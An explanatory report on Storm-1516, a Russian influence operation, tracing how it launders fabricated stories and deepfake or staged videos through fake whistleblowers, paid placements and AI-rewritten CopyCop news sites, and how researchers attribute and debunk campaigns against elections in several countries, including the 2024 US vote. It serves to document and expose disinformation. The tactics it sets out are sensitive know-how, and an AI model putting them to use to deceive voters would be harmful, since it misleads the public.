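# Storm-1516's election interference campaigns, 2023–2026

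## What Storm-1516 is and how its fabricated stories spread

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation, a coordinated effort to shape opinion in other countries while hiding who is behind it. Its operators invent a story about a politician, usually involving corruption, crime or sexual abuse, and supply a video or document as proof. They then spread the story through a series of websites and social media accounts until it resembles news. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his wife, Olena Zelenska, were the first regular targets. According to a Bloomberg investigation described in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), more than 40 percent of the fabricated stories still concern Ukraine, and another third concern elections elsewhere.

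The first known story dates from August 2023, when an invented journalist named Mohammed Al-Alawi falsely claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property in an Egyptian seaside resort. That autumn, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, began to see a pattern. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), published that December, described twelve false stories that had all spread by the same route. Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center soon named the operation Storm-1516. According to PolitiFact, the company labels emerging groups with the word "Storm" and a four-digit number. Microsoft has called the operation Neva Flood since March 2025, but researchers and journalists have mostly kept the older name.

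Microsoft regards Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026). The agency was a Russian propaganda company that Yevgeny Prigozhin, leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded in 2014 to spread falsehoods about the new conflict in Ukraine. It became notorious for using fake social media accounts to try to influence the 2016 American presidential election. Prigozhin died in the same month that the first Storm-1516 story appeared. VIGINUM, the French government service that detects and documents foreign digital interference, thinks that parts of his apparatus then went to work for the new operation, though it could not confirm every link that Microsoft drew. Western and Ukrainian intelligence officials point to Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military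 intelligence service, as the operation's current sponsor, with oversight from the Kremlin, according to *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Big Take podcast.

The method has changed since the agency's day. Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, argued that Russian operations now rely less on invented personas and more on real influencers, whose audiences already trust them. They considered hiring influencers cheaper and possibly more effective.

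### From first posting to politicians

Linvill and Warren call the method narrative laundering, by analogy with money laundering. Somebody places a false story where its origin is hard to see, passes it through layers of intermediaries, and eventually gets real people and credible outlets talking about it. The KGB used the same method in 1983, when it planted a letter in an Indian newspaper it had set up years earlier. The letter falsely claimed that the United States had created the AIDS virus, and the KGB later cited it as a source. Setting up a website and filling it with AI-generated text takes much less money and time than founding a newspaper did.

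VIGINUM reconstructed the modern distribution chain from 77 fabricated stories that it had tied to Storm-1516 between August 2023 and March 2025. Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025) presents the findings in English. In 45 of the 77 cases, the story first appeared on a throwaway account on YouTube, X, Instagram or a similar platform. The account supposedly belongs to a whistleblower, such as a former employee or a chance witness. Some of these characters are given a backstory. "Jules Vincent", a fictitious French-speaking environmental journalist, posted about ecology for twelve days in November 2023 before publishing a false story about toxic waste in Ukraine.

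Since March 2024, the operators have increasingly used other people's accounts to post stories first, which gives the stories a large audience immediately. VIGINUM thinks the operators pay for these posts, and the person behind one American X account admitted taking $100 to post a video. Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues, who work for Alliance4Europe, DFRLab and other monitoring groups, also describe pro-Russian influencers as the first to spread the stories.

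The next step is laundering in the narrow sense, which VIGINUM confirmed for at least half of the stories. News outlets in countries such as Nigeria, Senegal, Kenya, Egypt or Turkey publish an article repeating the claim, and later posts cite the outlet as the source instead of the original anonymous video. At least seven times, the article bore a label such as "sponsored" or "promoted", or appeared in a section for paid content. One publisher, *The South African*, acknowledged receiving about €620 from an intermediary for an article with a false story about Kenyan workers moving to Germany. The operators often skip this stage when a well-known account has posted the story first.

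Nearly every story also passes through CopyCop, a network of fake news sites run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016. By March 2025 VIGINUM had linked 293 sites, live and defunct, to the network. The security company Recorded Future found more than 200 new ones that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025). Many use the names of plausible or long-closed local newspapers. They mostly publish real news reworded by AI, so the occasional fabricated story does not stand out. CopyCop sites can publish a story first or repeat it later, and at least 18 of VIGINUM's 77 stories first appeared there.

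Amplifiers then spread the stories, and many of them have ties to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a self-styled human rights group that Prigozhin founded in 2021 and that publishes invented investigations of Western governments. In *Writers of the Storm*, Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024) judged the behaviour of the Foundation and of Storm-1516 too closely linked to be explained by coincidence or shared sympathies. In their account, the Foundation and a sister body, the BRICS Journalist Association, maintain a circle of foreign influencers who distribute the output of both. The X account behind the largest number of stories, "Johnny Midnight", has published almost 60 items to more than 630,000 followers, and Meduza reported that its owner is unknown. Fake users have also pasted the stories into readers' comments under articles in the *Daily Mail* and on Fox News.

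The route varies from story to story. In late October 2024 a new account on a Russian-language Discord channel posted a video of men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting at and burning a mannequin in Trump campaign clothing. The men were not Ukrainian soldiers. Linvill and Warren followed the video from there to a fake Telegram channel, to the account of a Ukrainian separatist politician, and to a Russian state media page, before two influencers whom they place in the Foundation's network shared it. Twenty-six minutes after one of those posts another pro-Russian account on X put up the video, and within about a day its post had 12.4 million views. (A view count is the platform's tally of how often a post appeared on a screen. It does not show how many people watched, or what they made of it.)

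After this point, the operators don't need to pay or ask anyone to spread the stories. Russian embassies, state media and other Russian influence operations repeat them, and VIGINUM judges that they mostly do so on their own initiative. Western politicians sometimes repeat them too. American senators and representatives repeated the false claim that Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million, and Linvill and Warren say JD Vance, now vice-president, has publicly repeated at least one story.

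Such successes are the exception. Linvill and Warren estimated the minimum number of English-language posts about each of the first twelve stories they examined in the month after it appeared. Two stories, including the one about the yachts, passed 40,000 posts. Six did not reach 1,000, and one of these, about organ harvesting, had just over 25. The researchers call these figures extremely conservative, but the wide range suggests that the operation produces many stories cheaply and relies on the few that catch on.

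### Actors, edited footage and deepfakes

Almost every story relies on a video, and in the early years the video usually featured a hired performer. VIGINUM estimated that in more than half of its 77 cases the operators had recruited someone to play the whistleblower, read a voice-over or act in a staged scene. They matched the performer to the story. For example, an Arabic speaker narrated one about Islamic State fighters. The acting is seldom good. Performers tend to read from a script, often in disguise and in poor-quality footage, and many of those who speak French or English have a strong Eastern European accent.

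To support their stories, the operators have forged invoices, property records, government papers, newspaper pages and broadcasters' logos. In July 2024 they circulated an invoice that purported to show Zelenska buying a €4.5 million Bugatti; the carmaker denied the sale, and the invoice contained misspellings. Another video showed a counterfeit page from the British newspaper *The Independent*, dated after the video came out.

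Storm-1516 was using deepfakes, meaning video or audio that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not, by February 2024 at the latest. Deepfakes let the operators show a whistleblower's face, which people hired to play whistleblowers usually had to hide because internet sleuths might recognise them. The face in a deepfake may belong to a real person who has nothing to do with the story. The operators have also, though rarely, faked politicians' voices in supposedly leaked telephone calls.

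A single story can combine these techniques. The Bugatti invoice, for example, came with a video that, according to Big Take, showed traces of AI generation. The operation has come to rely more on synthetic material over time. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, listed deepfake videos among its regular tools, along with AI-enabled websites and inauthentic X accounts. By the spring of 2026, Bloomberg's reporters said the fakes had become much harder to spot within a year. The remaining flaws were small, such as a head that does not move with the body or lips that skip a syllable. The stories still follow much the same script, in which a witness with a document makes a claim that confirms what the intended audience already suspects.

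### The Cartier story

The false story that Linvill and Warren examined most closely claimed that Olena Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. She had travelled to the city with her husband in September 2023 for his speech at the United Nations, but Big Take pointed out that she was in Canada on the day of the supposed purchase.

The story began with a video in which a young woman said she had worked as an intern at the shop, and that Zelenska had taken offence at her service and had her dismissed. She said she had taken a copy of the receipt, which she held up just long enough for viewers to take a screenshot. The video supposedly came from her Instagram account, but nobody could check because the account was private by the time the story spread. An account with no other videos had posted the circulating copy on YouTube on 30 September.

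On 2 October NetAfrique, a French-language news site in Burkina Faso, published an article about the video. Within hours at least four more African sites had published versions of it, all citing the video as their only evidence. The first English version appeared on the website of *The Nation*, a Nigerian newspaper, which listed it among its "sponsored content". Readers who followed a link from social media would not have seen that listing.

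DC Weekly, one of Dougan's sites, ran the story on 3 October. The site presented itself as a Washington news outlet with more than twenty years of history and a staff of seventeen. Linvill and Warren found no sign that any of the seventeen was a real journalist. The byline on the Cartier article belonged to "Jessica Devlin", a supposedly acclaimed correspondent whose portrait was a photograph of the author Judy Batalion. The rest of the site's content was stolen or machine-generated. Since 20 September it had been publishing more than a hundred short articles a day that closely paraphrased Fox News reports, and a few of them still contained part of the language model's instructions. One report on an execution in Florida ended with a statement that it was "written without any mention of Fox News". Other leftover instructions were to take a cynical tone towards American support for Ukraine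 and a favourable one towards Donald Trump.

Also on 3 October, an X account called "Woke Martin", whose 306 followers were all empty accounts, posted the *Nation* article about a dozen times in replies to right-leaning influencers. One of them, "Lord Bebo", posted a thread on the story the next day that received nearly 750,000 views. More than three dozen Russian news outlets ran the story on 4 and 5 October, all citing the Nigerian paper. The Russian embassy in London also linked to it. Individual posts on X and TikTok passed a million views each.

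News outlets corrected the story fairly quickly. *Newsweek* published a fact check on 5 October, and on 7 October the Italian news site Open identified the woman in the video as a student and salon manager living in St Petersburg, who had never worked for Cartier. By then the story had circulated widely for several days.

The reach of the Cartier story is less certain than the usual figure suggests. Bloomberg's *Big Take* reported that the story briefly made up 11 percent of online conversation about the Zelenskys. The figure comes from Clemson's *Writers of the Storm*, which counted 52,732 posts on X in one week, or 10.6 percent of all posts about Zelensky or Zelenska, according to Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes* (2024). That implies a total of roughly half a million posts. But Defense One described the story only as one about Zelenska's use of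 Western aid money, which could also fit the Bugatti story, so only Bloomberg's report links the figure to Cartier. The figure also covers posts on a single platform and doesn't show how many people saw or believed the story. Later stories made up a larger share. Linvill and Warren wrote in 2025 that on the operation's best days, up to a third of the conversation about the couple on X mentioned one of its fabricated stories.

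### How researchers assign a story to the operation

Nobody claims responsibility for these stories, so every count of them depends on inference. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence and trust the combination more than any one kind.

Researchers first connected the stories by their format. Linvill and Warren grouped their twelve stories because each began with a first-person witness on a newly active account, then appeared on African or Arabic news sites, then on DC Weekly. VIGINUM found the same French-speaking man in three separate stories, twice in Paris and once in the ski resort of Courchevel. The same few amplifiers also often share a story within hours of its first posting. Technical records connect DC Weekly to Dougan. The site once shared an internet address with his personal site and a security certificate with his company, and an early registration entry for its domain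 listed "Mark Dugan" as owner. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, combined similar website forensics with social media analysis to examine 45 campaigns against Armenia that it attributes to the operation.

Technical records are the hardest evidence to explain away, but they are becoming less informative. Since early 2024, the people who run CopyCop have hidden more sites behind an anonymising service and placed many on shared commercial servers, where two sites having the same address proves little. Format is even weaker evidence because anyone can now read a description of it and copy it.

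Using shared amplifiers to identify Storm-1516's stories can lead researchers to include stories wrongly or to miss some. The influencers who spread the operation's stories also spread other people's, and their ties to it vary. In 2023 Linvill and Warren described Lord Bebo as an influencer whom Woke Martin had spammed; by 2025 they believed that whoever ran the account belonged to the Foundation's network. VIGINUM also found two cases in which Storm-1516 used its channels to spread a campaign that had started with the remains of the Internet Research Agency. Whether such a story counts as Storm-1516's depends partly on how the operation is defined.

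Overlapping labels also make it harder to tell who is behind a story. Euromaidan Press treated CopyCop and Storm-1516 as the same operation, but the Foundation and media linked to Russian intelligence also publish on CopyCop sites, so a story's presence there does not establish who made it. Other Russian operations are superficially similar. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* distinguished it from Storm-1679, which makes sham documentaries, and from Storm-1099, better known as Doppelganger, which clones the websites of real newspapers. Storm-1679 has at least two other names, Matryoshka and Operation Overload, according to *Creative Inquiry*, a page on student research at Clemson's Media Forensics Hub.

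Clemson's researchers had tracked 52 stories by early October 2024, but two news outlets attributed them differently. PolitiFact reported that the researchers believed the stories came from Storm-1516, while Defense One attributed the same number, over the same months, to the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Clemson said that Storm-1516 and the foundation are "part of a common structure" and share a distribution network, but that each has its own content. Adding the two articles' figures together would count the stories twice.

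## Which elections were targeted, according to Bloomberg and other trackers

*The Most Potent Weapon in Russia's Disinformation War*, a Bloomberg investigation from late April 2026, has the largest count of Storm-1516's fabricated stories, with more than 190 published since August 2023. According to Big Take, Stephanie Baker, who worked with the data journalist Priyanjana Bengani, identified nearly 200 posts and videos that "bear the hallmarks" of the operation. They looked for a slant that suited the Kremlin, sources that nobody could check, and the operation's usual whistleblowers, fake news sites and flawed documents. This method will miss stories that don't follow the usual pattern.

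Meduza reported that over 40 percent of the stories were about Ukraine and a third were about elections elsewhere, which works out to at least 76 and roughly 63 stories. The remaining 50 or so presumably include attacks on foreign leaders when no vote was near.

Meduza named elections in five countries: the United States in 2024, Germany and Moldova in 2025, and Hungary and Armenia in 2026. It also mentioned fabricated stories about French President Emmanuel Macron but did not link them to an election. Neither Meduza nor Bloomberg's podcast page gives a complete list of countries, so it is unclear whether Bloomberg counted France among those whose elections were targeted.

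Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Meduza reported several dozen items about Hungary and more than 25 about Armenia, and VIGINUM had already found at least 20 stories about earlier elections. These add up to about 70 or more, not counting any stories about Moldova, but a third of Bloomberg's set is only about 63. Some of the "items" may have been separate posts of the same story, or Bloomberg may not have classed every story about Armenia as electoral.

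Bloomberg also found that the operators produced stories at twice the rate in the first quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2025, even though Germany held a federal election in February 2025. By late March and early April 2026, new material appeared almost every day. Most of the growth probably came from Hungary, which voted in April, and Armenia, which voted in June. France and Germany saw no such rise. In the NewsGuard analysis *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) counted four new false claims against the two countries in January and February 2026, or two a month, compared with an average of two and a half a month in 2025.

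The Ukrainian Week gave a much higher figure, writing that Microsoft had recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the operation in the first quarter of 2026. It gave the same shares on Ukraine and elections for those videos that Meduza gave for Bloomberg's stories since 2023, so it seems to have merged two reports. Microsoft may have counted 1,000 videos of some kind, but the number is not a reliable measure of the operation's output.

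### Why the totals differ

Other trackers have published much lower totals than Bloomberg's.

| Tracker | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemson | August 2023 to 3 October 2024 | Narratives | At least 52 |
| VIGINUM | August 2023 to 5 March 2025 | Information operations | 77 |
| NewsGuard | 2025 | False claims against Ukraine, France, Germany and the United States | 56 |
| Bloomberg | August 2023 to April 2026 | Fabricated stories | More than 190 |
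| DFRLab | Spring 2025 to July 2026 | Campaigns against Armenia | 45 |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from their dates. VIGINUM's full report, published in May 2025 by the SGDSN (the French prime minister's defence and security secretariat), lists all 77 stories with their dates. Of these, 52 had appeared by 3 October 2024, when Clemson's count, as PolitiFact reported it, was also 52. The match is reassuring, but the two lists are not independent, because VIGINUM drew on published research, including Clemson's archive of the videos.

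Totals also depend on what is counted. "Narrative", "operation" and "claim" usually mean one invented story with all its videos, documents and articles, but trackers can divide stories differently. VIGINUM made separate entries for the Egyptian property story of August 2023 and its December sequel, which falsely accused Ukraine of murdering the first story's invented author. Counting posts and articles gives much larger totals. Huet and colleagues found 34 false claims against France and Germany between January 2025 and February 2026, which appeared in 175,000 posts and articles.

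NewsGuard has published two different figures for 2025. In December it counted 24 false claims by Storm-1516 that year, compared with 15 by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik combined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT—it's run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025). Two months later, Huet and colleagues counted 30 false claims against France and Germany, 25 against Ukraine and one against the United States. The December figure probably covered only claims about the war in Ukraine, since Huet and colleagues described the comparison with RT and Sputnik that way. If so, The Ukrainian Week overstated the finding when it wrote that Storm-1516 had generated more false content than the two outlets combined.

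Trackers also disagree about which stories to include and how to categorise them. VIGINUM lists five stories about German politicians or the German army between July and December 2024, whereas NewsGuard counted three false claims against Germany in the whole year. Some stories fit more than one category. A false report that Ukrainians had vandalised a German mosque, for example, could count as an attack on Ukraine or as an attempt to stir up trouble in Germany.

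Deciding whether a story is about an election also takes judgement. Of the 77 stories in its count, VIGINUM classed 35 as attacks on Ukraine and at least 20 as attempts to interfere in four elections. The 20 do not include a false claim, published in November 2024, that the chair of the German parliament's defence committee was a Russian agent. Germany voted less than four months later, so a broader definition would have included the claim.

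### Elections with documented campaigns

Of VIGINUM's 20 stories, at least twelve concerned the 2024 American presidential election and six the 2025 German federal election. The European Parliament election and the early French parliamentary election, both in 2024, had one each. *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), a French Foreign Ministry statement issued with VIGINUM's report, nevertheless used the early French election as its example of interference in a vote.

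VIGINUM's analysts at the SGDSN saw three apparent purposes in these stories: to smear a candidate, to help candidates and parties that suited the Russian government, and to cast doubt on the vote itself. A false report of destroyed ballots can serve the third purpose even after the count, whoever has won.

Some attacks on a country have targets other than its elections. NewsGuard counted eleven false claims against the United States in 2024 and only one in 2025. Huet and colleagues linked the drop to changes in aid to Ukraine. American aid fell by 99 percent in 2025, according to the Kiel Institute, a German think tank, while European military aid rose to 67 percent above its average for 2022 to 2024. But the United States had a presidential election in 2024 and no national election in 2025, which could explain much of the drop by itself.

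Both explanations have some support. France had no national election in 2025, but NewsGuard counted 17 false claims against it that year, plus one aimed at both France and Germany. Claims against France and Germany combined rose from 12 in the first half of the year to 18 in the second, well after Germany had voted. Many of the stories about France came soon after French statements or meetings in support of Ukraine. Moldova fits the electoral explanation better. *Disinformation update*, a newsletter by gnidaproject that follows the operation, reported that Storm-1516 stopped targeting Moldova once its election was over. In the run-up to Armenia's vote, gnidaproject described the operation as "almost tunnel-focused" on that country.

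The evidence linking these campaigns to Storm-1516 varies by country. For Germany, VIGINUM confirmed that CopyCop's operators had registered more than a hundred domain names between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025, and that the operation began using them on 6 December. For Moldova, Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues relied on patterns of behaviour that matched the operation's earlier work (*Still marching on(line)*). For Hungary, Euronews (2026) reported that researchers had linked a fake version of its website to Storm-1516.

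Two of the most recent cases are less certain. YAC News, a small outlet, published *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) shortly before the American midterm elections. The OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026), which concerns the 2027 election, is an AI-written summary that does not represent the organisation's official view.

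All the claims in this table are false.

| Election | Date | Kinds of false claim | Strength of assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | June 2024 | Sanctions evasion by the European Commission's president | Moderate: VIGINUM assigned one story |
| French parliament | June and July 2024 | Money for votes, on a copy of a party alliance's website | Strong: VIGINUM has high confidence that CopyCop's operators registered the site |
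| US president | November 2024 | Crimes by the Democratic candidates, violence against Trump supporters, ballot fraud | Strong: VIGINUM assigned at least twelve stories, and US authorities publicly attributed some to Russia |
| German parliament | February 2025 | Sexual abuse and corruption by politicians, ballot fraud | Strong: VIGINUM tied the stories to newly registered CopyCop sites |
| Moldovan parliament | September 2025 | Invented stories about President Maia Sandu | Moderate: the case rests on patterns of behaviour |
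| Hungarian parliament | April 2026 | Insults to Donald Trump by the opposition leader, Péter Magyar | Moderate: researchers linked the fake Euronews site to the operation, and Bloomberg found several dozen items |
| Armenian parliament | June 2026 | Assassinations, marriage scandals | Strong: DFRLab combined website forensics with social media analysis |
| US Congress | November 2026 | Invented claims about three Democratic Senate candidates | Tentative: YAC News is a small outlet |
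| French president | 2027 | Deepfakes and fake media about Raphaël Glucksmann, a likely candidate | Tentative: the OECD page is an AI-written summary |

### Georgia, Norway, Canada and the Baltic states

The country of Georgia may be listed among the targets because it was confused with the American state. A summary of Big Take mentions fake stories about "Georgia voter fraud", but the phrase refers to the state in the 2024 presidential election. None of the 77 stories on VIGINUM's list concerns the country, although it held a parliamentary election in October 2024, well within the period the list covers. VIGINUM was mainly watching for threats to French and European debate, so it could have missed a campaign in Georgian.

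Norway and Canada are also missing from VIGINUM's list, but this is much weaker evidence because the list stops on 5 March 2025, before Canada's federal election that April and Norway's parliamentary election that September. Neither country appears in Meduza's summary or the NewsGuard analysis. The case for Canada rests on a website for supporters of Alberta's independence, which may suggest an interest in dividing Canadians but is not a fabricated story about a candidate or a ballot.

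The Baltic states were targets, though probably not because of an election. Nika Aleksejeva's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (DFRLab, 2026) describes four false stories that circulated between 30 July and 17 August 2026. X accounts with earlier ties to Storm-1516 started or helped spread the stories, and the campaign copied reputable outlets' websites and logos. The link to Storm-1516 is weaker where the accounts only helped spread a story.

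Little evidence besides the timing links the campaign to Latvia's parliamentary election, which was due in October. Aleksejeva described the aim as undermining international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine, which suggests an audience abroad more than Latvian voters. She also placed the campaign in the context of fears that Russia was preparing to test NATO's resolve. Latvia is not among the countries where, by her account, researchers had found the operation meddling in elections, but her list also leaves out Hungary, so Latvia's absence is not conclusive.

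## The United States presidential election of 2024

Storm-1516's campaign around the American presidential election of 5 November 2024 began that spring. VIGINUM counted at least twelve stories, the first of which appeared on 19 April and was still set in Ukraine. It was a video whose narrator falsely claimed that the CIA was running a troll farm in Kyiv to defeat Donald Trump and re-elect Joe Biden. American intelligence officials judged the narrator's voice to be synthetic.

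The other eleven appear to fall between 30 August and election day. VIGINUM also listed two stories about American politics that it called conspiracy theories and apparently did not count among the twelve. In April the operators falsely claimed that the FBI had bugged one of Trump's homes. On 1 August a CopyCop site published audio clips, probably made with AI, of a fake telephone call in which Barack Obama and a former adviser appeared to know about a plot behind that July's attempt on Trump's life.

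Biden's withdrawal on 21 July explains part of the gap before the end of August. Russian operations at first struggled to adjust to it, according to Microsoft's *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* (2024). In late August Storm-1516 shifted its focus to the new Democratic candidate, Vice President Kamala Harris, and her running mate, Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota. The full report, Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), describes two other Russian operations, Doppelganger and Storm-1679, making the same shift at the same time. Microsoft's analysts had seen Russian operations converge on the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days of three consecutive presidential elections, and they inferred that the orders came from the top of the Kremlin. The timing in 2024 is weak evidence for that,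 because even without orders, any operation working against the Democrats had to find new material once the party changed its candidate.

The first of the new stories was a video in which performers playing Harris supporters staged an assault on a man who, according to those spreading the video, had been to a Trump rally. Microsoft thought the operators meant to stir up racial as well as political tension, and reported that the video received millions of views. In September, CopyCop's operators registered two domains for sites posing as Harris's official campaign site. An early October video instead promoted Trump, with a woman falsely thanking him for giving money to a cancer institute in Boston.

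### The hit-and-run story about Harris

On 2 September a website called KBSF San Francisco News published a false story that Harris had hit a 13-year-old girl with her car in 2011 and driven away. No such television station exists. In the accompanying video, a performer using the name Alicia Brown, which the article also spelled "Alisha", said that men working for Harris had frightened her mother into silence. A voice-over claimed that the girl had never walked again.

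The detail about the mother gave believers an answer to the objection that nobody had any record of the crash. PolitiFact's *No proof Kamala Harris injured a person in 2011 car crash* (Tuquero and Czopek, 2024) therefore covers more than police files. San Francisco's police found no matching report or emergency call. Tuquero and Czopek also found no news coverage from 2011, no matching person in California, and no obituary for the mother, whose recent death had supposedly freed her daughter to speak. Somebody had registered the station's web address on 20 August, thirteen days before the story came out. VIGINUM has since attributed the site to CopyCop with high confidence.

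The pictures were easier to debunk. A photograph of a car with a broken windscreen came from a 2018 accident in Guam. One X-ray came from a medical article about a rare disease that had led to broken ribs, and another from an article about pelvic fractures in children. The woman was probably real. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told PolitiFact that the interview looked like a "cheap fake", meaning that somebody had simply staged it. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo also found no signs of AI.

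The story attracted little notice for more than a day, until Liz Churchill, a self-described conspiracy theorist, linked to it on X on the morning of 3 September. Within minutes "miguelifornia", an account in a network of pro-Trump meme makers, shared the video in a post that drew more than 700,000 views. Another account, "I Meme Therefore I Am", shared it within the next two hours and drew more than 1.8 million. The two posts together had about 2.5 million views, though many people may have seen both. All three accounts already had American political audiences, and Tuquero and Czopek report no evidence that their owners knew where the story came from.

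The KBSF site had stopped loading by midday on 4 September. PolitiFact published its findings the next day, and Microsoft publicly attributed the story to Storm-1516 on 17 September. On 23 September, three weeks after the story appeared, American intelligence officials and the FBI confirmed that it was false, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

### The abuse claims against Walz

In October, several accusers who were either invented or lying about their identity falsely claimed that Walz had abused pupils when he was a schoolteacher. The claims came from more than one source, and an entry in the AI Incident Database distinguishes between them.

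One accuser was "Rick", supposedly a former exchange student from Kazakhstan whom Walz had taught in Nebraska. John Mark Dougan, who runs CopyCop, presented this story himself in a livestream. According to The Dispatch, he showed two heavily redacted images as evidence and declined to share unredacted versions, saying this would put his source at risk. Several prominent X accounts passed the story on. One mistakenly called the invented man "Jack". Another belonged to John Basham, a former city councilman in Reno, Texas.

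A second set of claims came from "Black Insurrectionist", an anonymous X account reportedly owned by an American. On 13 October it posted screenshots of what it said were emails from another former pupil. In *How an X account twisted facts*, Swann (2024) found inconsistent layouts and date formats in the supposed emails.

The third accuser appeared on 16 October, in a four-minute video on X. He used the name of a real man who had attended Mankato West High School in Minnesota, where Walz once taught. The Washington Post found the real man in Hawaii. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said Walz had never taught him and the person on screen had different teeth, hair, eyes and nose. By then the video had also spread on Instagram and Facebook. One post on X had more than 4.3 million views before it was deleted, according to Raw Story, citing WIRED. X labelled the video as manipulated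 media.

Experts disagree about how the operators made the video. WIRED ran it through several detection tools, which classified it as AI-generated, and VIGINUM also considers it a probable deepfake. Farid told CBS News that he thought it was another cheap fake, with one man impersonating another. The real man's description fits an impersonator well, but it would also fit a poor deepfake. The operators had previously invented a victim, but this time they used a real person's name and school, so anyone who looked him up could confirm those details.

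On 19 October more than 100 of Dougan's sites published the same article at once. The article cited an interview on the online show RedPill78, the Black Insurrectionist posts and the new video. WIRED credited the discovery to Alex Liberty, who tracks Russian propaganda networks. Liberty thought the operators might be sending similar accusations through different channels so that each would seem to confirm the others. The claims also appeared on MSN, a Microsoft news site.

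The evidence linking the video to Storm-1516 is good. Linvill said that the first account to share it, TheWakeninq, was part of the operation's distribution network. Dougan's part in the "Rick" story is documented. The evidence linking Black Insurrectionist to Storm-1516 is weaker. The New Republic, citing WIRED, wrote that experts believed the operation was behind the account. Dougan's sites cited the account's posts, but this shows only that they were useful to him, and the operation has spread other people's material before. The posts may well have been an American's own fabrication.

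American officials did not draw this distinction very clearly. On 22 October they said that Russia was behind recent posts about Walz, according to Axios' *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz* (2024). The reasoning an intelligence official gave that day, reported by Michigan Public (2024), was about the video. The official compared it with the hit-and-run story and called "staged direct-to-camera videos" a regular Russian tactic.

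The New Republic also wrote that the operation's stories had "lured" JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president. It was referring to Storm-1516's output over the previous year, so the remark is not evidence that Vance repeated the claims about Walz. The operators tried the same plot again during the 2026 midterms.

### Torn-up ballots in Bucks County

Less than two weeks before the election, the operators shifted their focus from the candidates to the voting process. Forecasters thought Pennsylvania was the state most likely to decide the election, and Bucks County, north of Philadelphia, was one of its closely watched areas. On the afternoon of 24 October, TheWakeninq posted a staged video of a man opening fake postal ballots from the county. He cursed Trump, tore up the ballots marked for him, and put those for Harris back in their envelopes. A green note in the picture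 read "Yardley Borough", a real town in the county.

District Attorney Jennifer Schorn received complaints about the video from across the county and a call from Yardley's police chief. Officials publicly called it a fabrication within three hours of it starting to spread widely, according to an Associated Press report published by WHYY, *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024). The envelopes were too dark a green and too glossy, and none had a voter's return address. Pennsylvania law also forbids officials to open postal ballots before 7 a.m. on election day. Schorn withheld some of her office's reasons for judging the video fake so that future forgers could not learn from them.

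Republicans also had good reason to expose the video, because they wanted their supporters to vote by post. The county party issued a statement the same day, which Payne (2024) reproduced in *Video Claiming To Show Destruction Of Trump Mail-In Ballots In Bucks County*. The party had consulted its own lawyers and the Trump campaign's, and it assured voters that its chair and staff had all voted by post. Scott Presler, a conservative activist who had registered voters in the county, called the video phony. So did America PAC, the campaign group Elon Musk had set up to support Trump. TheWakeninq then deleted its post and shared other people's posts calling the video fake.

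Local leaders rejected the video as a forgery within hours, but some didn't identify its source and took it as proof of how unscrupulous their American opponents were. Steve Santarsiero, who chaired the county's Democrats, called it an attempt by Trump's supporters to cast doubt on postal voting, as quoted in LevittownNow's *Video Showing Destruction Of Bucks County Ballot Is Fake* (2024). The Republican committee named nobody, but it grouped the video with other "dirty underhanded tactics", including threatening letters to Trump supporters.

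Linvill attributed the video to Storm-1516 on the day it appeared. He told Tuquero (2024), in *Video doesn't show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county*, that the most important clue was the account that had posted it. In CyberScoop's *Pennsylvania officials rebut false voter fraud claims from home and abroad* (2024), he added that the account, TheWakeninq, had shared the first Storm-1516 story in August 2023. He also thought the performer had a West African accent, and said the operation often hired people from immigrant communities in St Petersburg. The accent alone would be weak evidence, but the same account had introduced the Walz video eight days earlier.

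On Friday 25 October, CNN reported that American investigators suspected Russian operatives, citing two people briefed on the matter, in a story carried by KEYT (2024). That night the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video (ODNI, 2024). The agencies based this on information available to the intelligence services and on earlier Russian activity, but published no details. They did not name Storm-1516, so the attribution to that group rests on Linvill and other researchers.

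The video spread despite the early reply. It had hundreds of thousands of views on X, according to Michigan Public (2024). The Dispatch found four small accounts that had posted it within hours of each other with identical captions, and found part of the same wording on YouTube. People called county offices about it. Al Schmidt, Pennsylvania's secretary of state, said that anyone who had processed postal ballots could spot the fake "a mile away", but that most people had no such experience. He said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal authorities say fake video of Bucks County election workers was manufactured* (2024) that even something so simple could lead people to believe their votes wouldn't count.

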